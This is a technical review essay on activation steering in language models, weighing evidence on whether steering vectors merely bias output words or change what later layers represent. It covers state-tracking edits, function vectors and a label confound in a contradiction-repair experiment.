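| Steering | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
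|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Penultimate layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Best single layer | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Full training | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

With sampling, the last-layer vector closes just over half of the gap between the untrained and the fully trained Qwen, and about a fifth of the gap in Llama. Moving the vector one block earlier raises those shares to 77% and 57%. The best layers are earlier still, at layer 16 of 28 in Qwen and layer 9 of 32 in Llama (counting from zero).

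Under greedy decoding, the penultimate vector's lead over the last-layer vector in Qwen shrinks from 7.5 points to 0.9. Much of the extra block's benefit in Qwen may therefore come from concentrating the distribution, which makes bad draws less likely, rather than from improving the top-ranked word. Sinii and colleagues likewise suspect that single-layer vectors fall short of all-layer steering because they cannot reduce the randomness enough. In Llama, the last-layer vector gains nothing under greedy decoding.

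Layers 23 and 24 of Qwen stand out for their low sampled scores, about 21%. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the norm at the entrance of layer 25. A vector trained just after that norm did about as well as the vector trained at layer 25. The norm is on the branch that leads into attention, and the direct effect bypasses that branch, so the norm cannot weaken it. A vector at layer 23 could therefore have had the same direct effect as the last-layer vector by pointing the same way, yet the trained one scored eight points lower. Either the blocks in between would have interfered with that effect, or training did not find such a vector.

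### "To" and "Step"

The last-layer vector has only a direct effect on the output. In Qwen, its closest match in the unembedding is the row for "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. Sinii and colleagues measured how much the vector changed each token's probability at each point in the answers to 1,000 training problems. The largest increases were for "To", and they were concentrated on the first word. The vector raises the score of "To" equally at every position, but this fixed bias can make a large difference at the start of a solution because "To" already has a reasonable chance there.

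They then left the vector out and put "To" at the end of each prompt. The unsteered model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with both sampling and greedy decoding, about 75% of the gain from the vector. The original model wrote everything after "To", so it could evidently solve more problems than it did with its usual openings, perhaps because "To" tends to lead into a step-by-step solution ("To find the area, we ...").

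A prefix differs from a logit bias because it forces the word only once, while the vector acts at every step. The quarter of the gain that the prefix doesn't reproduce could come from other words the vector promotes or from the vector's effects later in the solution. Even so, the last-layer vector seems unlikely to have added any mathematical knowledge to the model.

The result in Llama is weaker. No token matches the vector closely (the highest cosine is 0.12), and the top entries are variants of "final" and "Step". The vector again changes probabilities mainly at the first word, mostly in favour of "Step". Adding "Step" to the prompt improves the unsteered model under both kinds of decoding, and with greedy decoding it works better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest this is because the vector is still applied after the first word and so disturbs later steps too. Vectors trained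 on another dataset, open-s1, favoured the same two openings.

### One block earlier

The vector trained at the penultimate layer passes through only one block, so Sinii and colleagues could test its routes to the output separately. In Skip-Layer, they added the vector after the last block instead, which leaves only its direct effect. In Skip-Attn, they added it between the last block's attention and MLP, so it reached the MLP but not attention.

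In Qwen, Skip-Layer lowered accuracy to roughly that of the last-layer vector. If the two scores are about equal, the direct effect alone accounts for around two-thirds of the penultimate vector's gain with sampling. Skip-Attn kept over half of the gain, and the paper concludes that the block processes the vector mainly through its MLP.

To find out what attention contributed, they let the vector affect one head's queries, keys or values at a time. Only the values of one head made much difference, and letting the vector affect them closed the remaining gap.

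Later positions read changed values from earlier ones, but Sinii and colleagues show that this need not involve any selection by attention. If the penultimate vector $v$ shifts every value by the same amount, the head's weighted average shifts by that amount too, whatever the weights are. Let $W_V$ be the matrix that turns the stream into values and $W_O$ the one that maps the head's output back to the stream. The head then adds the fixed vector $v\,W_V W_O$ in every context, so the MLP receives the penultimate vector plus this second constant vector. The argument ignores the norm before attention, which Sinii and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. However, a new vector trained between attention and the MLP scored 38.8%, slightly above the penultimate vector's 36.9%, which supports the argument.

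So in Qwen, the attention route probably contributes a nearly constant shift, and most of the dependence on context has to come from the MLP. Even that dependence seems limited, since the output shift that the penultimate vector causes at a typical token has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the average shift over all tokens. For a vector added after the last block, this figure is 1 by construction.

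Besides "To", the words that gain probability include "process words" such as "calculations" in place of "solution", which Sinii and colleagues think may stop the model from finishing too soon. Line breaks and the markers that open a Python comment also gain probability. In these runs, the vector reached the unembedding directly as well as through the MLP, so the examples don't show which words depended on the MLP. The direct path alone could produce a fixed preference for "calculations" over "solution".

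In Llama, Skip-Layer again scores about as well as the last-layer vector, but that is only around a third of the penultimate vector's gain. Skip-Attn keeps about 70% of that gain. No single set of queries, keys or values accounts for the rest, and no whole head does either, so several heads probably contribute together. The shift at the output is also less uniform in Llama, with a cosine of 0.78 to its average.

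Yet a new vector trained between attention and the MLP reached 19.9% in Llama, nearly the same as the penultimate vector's 20.1%. Sinii and colleagues take this to mean either that the original vector bypasses attention after all or that its effect is spread across many heads. The Skip-Attn result counts against the first explanation, because the original vector lost 30% of its gain when it skipped attention. The new vector shows only that another vector can do as well without attention. Similarly, Skip-Layer measures the direct effect of a vector at a place it was not trained for, so the vector trained at the last layer is the fairer measure of what a bias can achieve.

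### Similar shifts from most layers

Steering vectors added at earlier layers pass through many blocks before the output. To see how these blocks change a vector's effect, Sinii and colleagues recorded the difference between the steered and unsteered streams for each token at every later layer. One layer after the vector is added, this difference is still nearly the same for all tokens, with cosines of at least 0.8 to the average in Qwen. It then varies more between tokens, before becoming more uniform again near the output. After a few layers, it is nearly orthogonal to the vector that training finds at that layer.

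For each steering layer in Qwen, Sinii and colleagues averaged the resulting shift at the output over all tokens, then compared the averages. The averages for layers 0 to 26 all have cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another, though they form two clusters, with the break after layer 17. Their similarity to the last-layer vector is only about 0.21. Llama shows the same pattern.

Twenty-seven independently trained vectors push the final state in much the same direction on average. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the view that steering at earlier layers does something other than bias the output. Perhaps this direction is a better logit bias than the one learned at the last layer, and the blocks in between only convert each vector into it. The paper itself calls the averages "unembedding biases".

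A similar average does not establish this, because very different effects can have the same average. Suppose a vector adds 4 to the logit of "sad" in the half of contexts that are about a loss and nothing in the rest. Its average effect is the same as a logit bias of 2, but the bias would also make "sad" more likely in descriptions of birthday parties. In Qwen, the typical token's shift has a cosine with the average shift of 0.70 for the layer-16 vector and 0.57 for the layer-0 vector. If all the shifts had about the same length, a cosine of 0.70 would leave about half of each shift's squared length outside the common direction. These cosines also compare shifts in the residual stream, not in the logits, so a large shared component could lie in directions that the unembedding barely amplifies, while smaller differences elsewhere decide the next word.

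The evidence so far doesn't show whether the variable part improves accuracy or is just noise that the blocks add to a useful constant part, but the scores in the table offer some evidence that it matters. An average shift is itself a vector that could be added after the last block, so training at the last layer could in principle have found it. If training there came close to the best possible vector, no average shift can score much above 29.4% with sampling, and the remaining ten or so points of the layer-16 vector's score must depend on context. Sinii and colleagues treat each layer's score as an upper bound on what one fixed vector can achieve there. But the low scores at layers 23 and 24 suggest that training may sometimes miss a better vector, so the bound is not certain.

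Vectors trained by a different method also work poorly near the output. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to make a model imitate a copy of itself that had been through reinforcement learning. They tested five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 families on mathematics, science, code and instruction following. Adding one fixed vector at each of a range of layers recovered over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks. When they steered only one layer, fixed vectors worked well in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output, where further training soon stopped helping much. The training signal was about as strong there as in the early layers, so weak gradients don't explain the difference.

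They then kept the direction of each late vector fixed and added a small gate that set its strength for each token based on the hidden state. This improved the results at all four late layers they tested. A control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not reproduce the gain, so the extra parameters alone are unlikely to explain it. The gate was mostly close to fully on or fully off in late layers, but took a wide range of values in lower and middle layers.

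The late vectors make words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" more likely. These words are useful when a solution has gone wrong and unhelpful in the middle of a correct step, so it makes sense that a gate would help. Cai and colleagues suggest that a fixed vector at an earlier layer needs a gate less because the remaining blocks make its effect depend on context. Their experiment shows that context-dependent strength is valuable near the output, but it does not directly show that later blocks make an earlier vector's effect depend on context.

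A more direct test would be to compute the average final shift that the layer-16 vector causes, add that average after the last block of the unsteered model, and score the result on the same six benchmarks. A score near 40% would mean that the vector had been acting as a logit bias, and that training at the last layer had failed to find one that good. A score near 29% would mean that the extra points depend on how the shift varies from token to token. Skip-Layer cannot replace this test, because it removes the whole mediated effect, including any part that is the same in every context. Sinii and colleagues do not report this test, and it is unclear whether anyone else has tried it.

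## What a change in representation would have to do

A steering vector's effect can vary between contexts even if the vector changes nothing that the model represents. In the last section's example, a single neuron made the effect on "sad" vary for reasons unrelated to whether anyone in the text was sad. To support a claim about representation, the effect has to vary as one would expect if the model used the edited state to represent what it is supposed to stand for.

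### Three claims about a steering result

Suppose a researcher adds a vector meant to make a model treat a character as bereaved, and the model then outputs "sad" more often. The result might show only that the vector changed the output. It might also show that the vector's direction was responsible, if equally long vectors in other directions don't have the same effect. Or it might show that later layers used the edited state as information that the character is bereaved. Shih and colleagues call these properties behavioural efficacy, directional specificity and state-like use, and point out that steering research often conflates them.

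A vector added after the last block can have efficacy and specificity without any state-like use. If it points along the unembedding row for "sad", it raises that word's logit far more than a random vector of the same norm would. But there are no later blocks to compute what might follow from a bereavement, such as the character turning down a party invitation.

Philosophers similarly distinguish carrying information from using it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age, although nothing in the tree uses that information. For the kind of representation the paper is concerned with, later operations must also be sensitive to what a state is about. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a comparable "use criterion", proposed by Harding in 2023, which requires a system to use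 the information in its activations to perform a task. Published evidence on steering often doesn't show such use. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) notes that work on task vectors and activation steering does not by itself distinguish a fixed direction from an operation that depends on the input.

To test whether the model uses the edited content, a researcher needs to know what should follow from it. This is rarely clear in ordinary text, since a bereaved character could do many things next. Shih and colleagues therefore built a task with an exact rule.

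### Editing a state the model has written down

In this task, a state consists of a region (C, F, J or M) and a phase (P or R). The moves Q and T, and their inverses W and Z, change the state. The region depends only on which moves the prompt contains, but the phase also depends on their order. Starting from C, Q followed by T leads to region M, as does T followed by Q, but the two orders end in opposite phases. The exact rules come from two eight-element mathematical groups, the quaternion group $Q_8$ and the dihedral group $D_8$.

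Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a starting state and a list of moves, and to write the state after each move before giving the final answer. Suppose the starting state is C, P and the first move is Q, which leads to F, P. If the second move is Q again, the next state is C, R. If it is W, which undoes Q, the next state should be C, P again.

The edit takes place after the model has "F P" in its trace. At the position of the "P", the researchers change the residual stream so that it resembles the stream for phase R, and leave the text alone. A model that computes from the edited phase should then give the opposite answer in both cases:

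| Second move | Next phase from F, P (as written) | Next phase from F, R (as edited) |
|---|---|---|
| Q | R | P |
| W | P | R |

To build the edit, they averaged the stream entering layer 12 of 28 over many examples of each state and took the difference between the two phases in each region. They kept only the part of this difference in a 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional stream, making this a rank-16 edit. They then tested it on held-out examples, with the correct trace supplied up to the edited token.

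The model's next phase agreed with the edited state in 80% of cases for $Q_8$ and 91% for $D_8$. With rank-16 edits in random or orthogonal subspaces, agreement was about 2%. Since there are only two phases, this means the model almost always continued from the unedited state. Replacing the whole activation with the average for the edited state worked no better than the rank-16 edit. The effect reached full strength with only one dimension in $Q_8$ and two in $D_8$.

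These scores alone could leave doubt about whether the edit supplies a state or an answer. The move-swap control tests this by keeping the edited state fixed and changing the next move. It measures how often the model gives the phase that follows from the actual move, minus how often it gives the phase that would follow from the other move, using only examples where the two phases differ. An edit that always produced the same phase would score zero, because it would be right for one move and wrong for the other. The scores were 0.57 in $Q_8$ and 0.68 in $D_8$.

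A constant logit bias cannot pass this control. Let $x_Q$ and $x_W$ be the unedited log-odds of R against P after each move. The unedited model prefers R after Q and P after W, so $x_Q > 0$ and $x_W < 0$. A bias adds the same amount $\delta$ to both, and to match the edited state it would need

$$x_Q + \delta < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad x_W + \delta > 0.$$

The first condition requires a negative $\delta$ and the second a positive one. Increasing the strength doesn't help, because a bias large enough to reverse one answer only reinforces the other. The final norm doesn't help either, because its rescaling cannot change the sign of the original log-odds.

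The model also predicts the next phase at a later position than the edit, so the edit can affect that prediction only through attention, as with vectors added at image tokens. In $Q_8$, blocking a single attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's selectivity. In $D_8$ the route was less concentrated, and blocking four connections together removed 69%. An effect that travels through attention could still be a constant push towards R, so the move-swap control is the more important evidence.

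Because the prompt lists all the moves before the trace begins, the activation at the current phase could already contain the next phase, and changing it might just supply the answer directly. In the conflicting-continuation control, Shih and colleagues copied in the activation from a real example of the edited state whose next phase was the opposite of the one the test called for. The model followed the move in its own prompt 80% of the time in $Q_8$ and 90% in $D_8$, and the copied example's continuation only 20% and 10% of the time.

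The results replicated in a second model, Mistral-7B, where agreement was 93% and 94% and both controls scored between 0.84 and 0.89. Versions of the models trained only on final answers failed, as did the original pretrained models, even though a linear classifier could read the current phase perfectly at the edited token. Information can evidently be readable without being useful to the model. But these versions were poor at working out the next phase, so their failure can't show that a model with a working state didn't use it.

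The edit was less reliable when Qwen wrote the trace itself. Among traces that were correct up to the edited token, one-step agreement was 90% in $D_8$ but 66% in $Q_8$, below the 70% pass mark the researchers had set in advance. Final answers followed the edited state in 85% of cases in $D_8$ and 72% in $Q_8$.

The edited content is also much simpler than a mood or a belief. The phase is a literal token in the trace, so the edit may do little more than make later layers treat a P in the text as an R. This still counts as using the edited value for what it stands for, since typing R would have the same consequences. But the model learned to store phases this way by training on written traces.

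When no single rule is available, researchers can compare states by how the model responds to several later tasks. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) record a hidden state before choosing an operation, such as comparing or inverting a relation. Two states that give the same answer now may lead to different answers after the operation. In the state-tracking task, for example, two runs could both print P while only one carries an edit to R.

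### Function vectors and the natural state

Most steering vectors come with no rule for what should happen next. Function vectors are a well-studied example. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built them from prompts containing worked examples, such as pairs of words and their opposites. They found the attention heads whose average outputs did most to restore correct answers when a prompt's examples had shuffled labels, and summed those outputs into one vector. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adding such a vector at layer 9 raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt contained no worked examples.

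When Todd and colleagues added function vectors in late layers, the effect fell sharply. They take this to suggest that the vectors trigger nonlinear computation in the layers that follow. The drop is evidence against a purely direct effect, which needs no later layers, but it doesn't show what those layers compute.

Shih and colleagues first tried a similar vector in the $Q_8$ task. It produced the correct next phase for the edited state on 64% of held-out examples, against 80% for their own edit. If the moves are balanced, a push towards one phase regardless of the move would be right only half the time, so the vector probably did affect something like a state. But it was more than twice as long as their edit, with a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to it, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. These measurements can't rule out that later layers converted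 it into the same stored phase.

They then used ordinary language tasks to test what they call the correspondence hypothesis, which is that a function vector recreates the activation the model naturally produces at that layer when it performs the task. If so, copying in the natural activation should work, and so should a vector scaled down to the size of the natural change.

The two tasks were to put verbs into the past tense, tested on Qwen2.5-7B, and to translate English into Spanish, tested on Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt had ten worked examples and came in two versions. In one, every word was paired with its correct answer. In the other, the answers were shuffled, so that "dog" might go with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". The researchers ran each model on the shuffled version and tried to restore the correct behaviour by changing the stream at the last token, using 64 new prompts per model.

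They measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen block and every later block. This includes the last block, so for the first token of the answer the reference must reproduce the correct prompt's prediction exactly. The table shows the average gain from each intervention as a percentage of the reference gain:

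| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at one block | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Function vector | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the vector's norm | 61.2 | −10.1 |
| Another task's function vector, same norm | 66.5 | −2.8 |
| Random direction, same norm | 17.5 | −31.6 |

The function vectors worked, but their norms were 77 times the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Neither the natural activation nor the scaled-down vector had much effect, so the correspondence hypothesis fails in both settings.

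The bottom rows of the table show whether the effect is specific to the vector's direction. In Llama, only the vector for the right task had a clear positive effect. In Qwen, another task's vector did at least as well, so it's hard to say that the right one worked because it encoded the past tense. The comparison covers one task, layer and strength per model, all chosen because steering worked well there, so it doesn't show a general difference between Qwen and Llama.

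The choice of layer may explain much of the failure to transplant the natural activation. The heads that supplied the vectors were in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama. Shih and colleagues edited early blocks, before those heads had written anything to the stream. The natural activation at those blocks could easily lack most of the information about the task, and the small size of the natural change fits this explanation.

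Other experiments have successfully transplanted natural states at better-chosen layers. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) inserted a state from one task into a prompt demonstrating another. When the prompt showed examples of taking the last item of a list and the inserted state came from the task of taking the first, the model took the first item with 78% accuracy. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) also copied a single final-position state into prompts without real examples. At suitable layers, a state drawn from three or more examples matched the accuracy of giving the model the examples themselves. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) searched for the best layer for each task before transplanting states.

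*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) suggests roughly where a transplant might have worked in Llama. On tasks where patching worked well in a Llama base model, it first restored half of the lost accuracy at layers 12 to 18. Repeating the one-block test in that range would be more informative than another failure at block 8.

Even if the hypothesis failed at every layer, the vectors might not be logit biases. The model could have reached a usable task state in an unusual way, or spread it across several positions, whereas the one-block transplant changed only the last token and left the shuffled examples in place.

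A supplementary experiment counts against a direct bias on the output words. When Shih and colleagues added the same vectors only after the final block, the effect was −3% of the reference in Qwen and 6% in Llama, and neither differed clearly from zero. They call the experiment inconclusive because a numerical check fell outside its tolerance, though the check seems to concern the control vectors rather than this result. The later layers might still have turned the vector into a fixed preference for certain words.

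Another of their tests found signs of such a preference. They kept the task the same, told the model to answer with one of two arbitrary labels, and then swapped which label meant the correct answer. Part of steering's effect stayed with the same literal label after the swap, particularly in Qwen, and the part that depended on the labels' roles pointed slightly away from the correct label. If steering had strengthened a general sense of the correct answer, its effect should have switched labels too.

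### An edit that works only at unnatural size

The function vectors raise the question of whether an edit can count as a change in representation if it works only at many times the natural size. It would be too strict to require that the model could reach the edited state without steering, because almost every steering vector would fail, whatever its size. According to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), steered activations almost surely do not match those produced by any prompt, even when the vector is an ordinary difference of averages.

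Departures from natural activations can matter, though. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmless departures, which don't affect what later layers compute, from "pernicious" ones, which activate pathways that natural inputs never activate. In the paper's small example, a state has four entries and feeds three neurons that output zero for negative inputs. The network assigns the state to class A if the neurons' total output is positive, and otherwise to class B. Class A contains the states $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and class B contains $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$.

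The difference between the class averages is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to either B state makes the network answer A. For $(0,0,1,1)$, the output comes from a neuron that also responds to one of the natural A states. For $(0,0,1,0)$, it comes entirely from a neuron that is inactive on all four natural states, so the vector works through a hidden pathway. The vector's length is 0.87, less than the distance between any A state and any B state, so an edit doesn't have to be unusually large to use a hidden pathway.

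Larger experiments also suggest that distance is a poor guide. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful edits had depended on them. On one task, choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", distance from the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at identifying the successes that relied on a planted pathway. Those successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.

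A test of the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each later neuron to its natural range for the answer in question and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The test identified most of the planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their range, but it did not reliably identify those that combined normal values in an abnormal way. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits, including differences of averages, relied on out-of-range activity. This is reassuring, but the result comes from a few simple tasks, and the test could have missed abnormal combinations of normal values.

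An oversized edit could still change a representation. If the phase edit had worked only at fifty times its natural size, but the model still went on to P after Q and to R after W, the later layers would be using the edited phase as a phase. The experiment would just be weaker evidence of how the model stores phases when nobody interferes. Grant and colleagues similarly stress that whether a departure does harm depends on the claim being made. Someone who only wants to control the output may not mind a hidden pathway.

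Results at very large strengths are still somewhat suspect, since the direct effect eventually dominates. The path between two natural states may matter as well as the distance. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering along a straight line with steering along a curved surface fitted to natural activations, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The curved paths produced outputs more like those of the unsteered model. For a concept such as weekdays, a straight line may pass through states that don't correspond to any day.

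### A change of topic that also raises topical words

A steering vector for the sea might make "wave", "salt" and "ship" more likely in every context. A bias on the logits would have this effect, but those words would also become more likely in most places if the model represented the text as being about the sea. Their increased probability is therefore poor evidence for either explanation. If "wave" becomes more likely halfway through a list of chemical elements, that does suggest a bias, but the vector might also be changing the topic.

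A better test would measure an effect of the topic on words unrelated to it. "Bow" rhymes with "cow" if it means the front of a ship, and with "go" if it means a weapon. After an ambiguous sentence such as "He looked at the bow", one could ask the model whether "bow" rhymes with "cow" or "go". If the vector makes the model interpret "bow" as part of a ship, the model should favour "cow", which has little to do with the sea.

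A fixed bias might happen to favour "cow" too, so a second question should ask which of the two words does not rhyme with "bow". A model that represents "bow" as part of a ship should now favour "go". The two questions work like the moves Q and W, and no constant bias can shift both answers in the right direction. The unsteered model would first have to answer both questions correctly when an earlier sentence mentions a ship. Otherwise, a failure under steering might only show that the model is bad at rhymes.

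A vector could pass this test and still make "wave" more likely in a bread recipe. It would then have both changed the topic and biased the output, and a count of sea words would not separate the two effects.

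## A reasoning repair that turned out to push one label

Accuracy can mislead in the same way as a count of sea words. If every right answer on a benchmark is the same word, a steering vector can get a perfect score just by raising that word's logit.

### How an answer word gets into the vector

To correct a model's mistakes, researchers often subtract its average activation on items it got wrong from its average on items it got right. Suppose the task is to judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"), and the model correctly answers two of four items whose correct answer is "contradiction". For simplicity, let the activation just before the answer have only two entries. The first is 1 if the item is about marriage and −1 if it is about parenthood. The second is 1 if the model is about to answer "contradiction" and −1 if it is about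 to answer "entailment".

| Item | Model's answer | State |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is married to Bob, so Ann is married to Ann | contradiction | (1, 1) |
| Cal is Dan's father, so Dan is Cal's father | contradiction | (−1, 1) |
| Eve is married to Finn, so Eve is married to Eve | entailment | (1, −1) |
| Gus is Hal's father, so Hal is Gus's father | entailment | (−1, −1) |

The successes average (0, 1) and the failures (0, −1), so the steering vector, their difference, is (0, 2). The topic cancels, leaving only the answer. Near the output, this vector pushes the model towards "contradiction" on every item, including those where the hypothesis follows from the premise.

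A real state has thousands of entries, and some may record whether the model detected the conflict. But in a set like this one, the model is right exactly when it answers "contradiction", so averaging over more items can't separate the two. If a fraction $p_+$ of the successes and $p_-$ of the failures have the answer "contradiction", the vector contains the label direction in proportion to $p_+ - p_-$, which here has its maximum value of 1.

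Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, call this the label-outcome confound. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists other unwanted differences that can enter a vector in the same way, including length, syntax, shared vocabulary and task framing.

### A perfect score on contradictions

Yuan and Vlachos found the confound in a vector that seemed to repair a reasoning failure. They generated premise-hypothesis pairs from relations in Wikidata, in four families of rules. Two families have the answer "entailment": if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice, and if Alice is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Charlie, then Alice is taller than Charlie. The other two have the answer "contradiction". One infers from Alice's marriage to Bob that she is married to herself. The other infers that Alice is next to Charlie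 because she is next to Bob and Bob is next to Charlie. (This last label is debatable, since three people at a small round table all sit next to one another, but the dataset has no label for an open question.)

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the paper's main model, answered "entailment" almost every time. On a set of 16,384 items, it got 99.7% of the entailments right and none of the 4,957 contradictions. In a larger test, 12 of 18 models correctly labelled fewer than 1% of contradictions. Five of those 12 also got fewer than 10% of the entailments right, so their errors were not specific to contradictions.

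For Llama, Yuan and Vlachos built a success-minus-failure vector at layer 13 of 16, scaled it to a length of 1.5 and added it at each generated token. At first they applied it only to the two contradiction families. The model then labeled every contradiction correctly, and its answers on entailments did not change. As they point out, those answers could not have changed, because the vector was not applied to entailments. The perfect score on contradictions doesn't show much either, because a model that always answers "contradiction" would also get it.

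The main test, Cross-Rule Transfer, removes the switch and applies the vector to rules that use the same two labels and that the model already handles with at least 95% accuracy. On 500 entailment items, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. All the errors were false "contradiction" labels, which rose from 2 to 298. Repeated samples of 500 gave nearly the same figure. A standard check for side effects on unrelated questions, such as trivia, would probably have missed the problem because "contradiction" is rarely a plausible answer there.

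A vector built with principal component analysis instead of the difference of averages cut accuracy to 44.2%. Yuan and Vlachos also tried MNLI, a standard set of natural-language inference items. A vector built from failures on MNLI reduced accuracy from at least 95% to 35.4% on items the model had handled well. They describe this check only briefly, but it suggests the problem isn't confined to their templates.

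### The vector against a plain bias

Yuan and Vlachos prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then give a label. The model got every contradiction right when they added the vector only at the label token, and none right when they added it only during the reasoning. This is their best evidence about the mechanism, because it shows that the vector did not work by improving the written argument.

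But it doesn't show that the vector acted only on the word, because at the label token the vector still passed through the remaining blocks, where it might have served as a judgement that the pair was contradictory. Yuan and Vlachos also observed that steered models gave the label immediately, though they could have written a rationale first. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that steering left the reasoning unaltered.

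They then compared the vector with a direct logit bias. They added 3.0 to the label word's logit, chosen to match the vector's effect on the logits, and did not change the residual stream. Without the switch, the bias and the vector both scored 68.3% on the original dataset. The two methods also scored the same on three other 100-item reasoning tests: 50% on CLUTRR (family relations), 29% on SpartQA (spatial relations) and 46% on ProntoQA (deduction).

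The three matching test scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the steered Llama answered "contradiction" to all 300 items, and any method that does so gets exactly these scores. On SpartQA, accuracy fell from 71% to 29% because the model switched from one constant answer to another.

The two methods also scored the same in Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct, whose answers were not quite constant. But two methods can each get 56 items out of 100 right and still disagree on many of them. The most direct evidence of agreement comes from a pilot with random sampling, where Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) was at least 0.94. A stricter comparison would fit a bias to the whole vocabulary and compare probabilities on each item.

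The other controls are harder to interpret. Steering at layer 2 raised accuracy from 63.4% to 78.9% but made 3,465 right answers wrong. Yuan and Vlachos contrast this weak, unspecific effect with the clean result at layer 13. But the clean result depended on the switch, which they evidently did not use at layer 2. Without the switch, the layer-13 vector lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 68.3%. The layer-2 vector did better on that comparison, but the two tests had different starting scores, so they didn't use the same items.

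Yuan and Vlachos also shuffled the "success" and "failure" labels before building a vector, and the resulting vector still changed every "entailment" answer on contradiction items to "contradiction". They attribute this to the confound. However, a random split should spread both answers about evenly across the two groups, so the vector should favour one answer only slightly, and which one should be random. Scaling the vector to a fixed length could strengthen that push, but about half of all shuffles should then push towards "entailment". Random vectors of the same length had no effect, so the shuffled vector's effect depended on its direction. Results from many separate shuffles would be more informative.

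Finally, Yuan and Vlachos transferred the Llama vector to Qwen through a linear map fitted on 1,000 pairs of activations. Qwen's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 96.6%, while a random map left it at 6.2%. The two models therefore seem to have corresponding directions. These could represent the word "contradiction", as they conclude, or the judgement that two statements conflict.

### How much of the diagnosis survives

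Only Llama had a valid Cross-Rule Transfer test. Qwen started at 45.2% accuracy on the entailment rules, below the 95% threshold, and Yuan and Vlachos present its result only as a comparison. Qwen's vector pushed towards "entailment" and raised accuracy to 74.2%. Gemma-4-E4B-It would have qualified with 98.9%, but they do not report testing it.

Their mathematical explanation is also incomplete. They write the effect on the logits as $\alpha v W_U$, which is exact only after the last block and without the final norm. At layer 13 of 16, a few blocks and the norm still follow. The explanation also requires the vector to be closely aligned with the difference between the unembedding rows for the two labels. One of their tables lists this alignment as "High" without a number, and in the appendix they leave the cosine similarity for later work, even though anyone with the weights can compute it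 in seconds.

A more serious problem is that the main text and the table conflict on strength. In the main text, Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength recovers the contradictions without ruining the entailments, and that 0.5 is too weak to recover anything. But in their table for the vector without the switch, source accuracy is 100% at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and 68.3% at 1.5 and 2.0. Perhaps the 100% figures cover only contradiction items, as a sentence in the appendix suggests, but even then 0.5 was not too weak. The 68.3% is also hard to reconcile with the main result. If it covers the same 16,384 items as the baseline, at least 54% of entailments must have stayed right, compared with 40.4% in the sample of 500.

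The disagreement matters because a logit bias can sometimes pass Cross-Rule Transfer. Suppose the unsteered log-odds of "contradiction" against "entailment" are −1 for every real contradiction and −4 for every entailment. The model then always answers "entailment", although its scores separate the two kinds perfectly. A bias of 2 on "contradiction" corrects every answer, and a bias of 5 turns them all into "contradiction". If the 100% figures are right for both kinds of item, Llama may have needed only a lower threshold for "contradiction", and 1.5 was too strong. Passing the test therefore doesn't establish a "reasoning circuit repair", although the protocol assumes it does.

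Failing it doesn't prove that the vector is a logit bias, either, because a vector that made later blocks represent every pair of statements as conflicting would also produce false "contradictions".

At the strength used, the layer-13 vector made Llama answer "contradiction" indiscriminately, and it did so at the label token. It did not repair the model's ability to tell contradictions from entailments. The vector most likely pushed the model toward that label, but Yuan and Vlachos have not shown that it is equivalent to a logit bias, or that steering in late layers generally works this way.

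### When the pushed word comes first

Pushing the model towards a final label comes too late to improve the reasoning, because the model has already written it. In the experiments of Sinii and colleagues, by contrast, the vectors favoured "To" as the first word, which changed what the model wrote afterwards.

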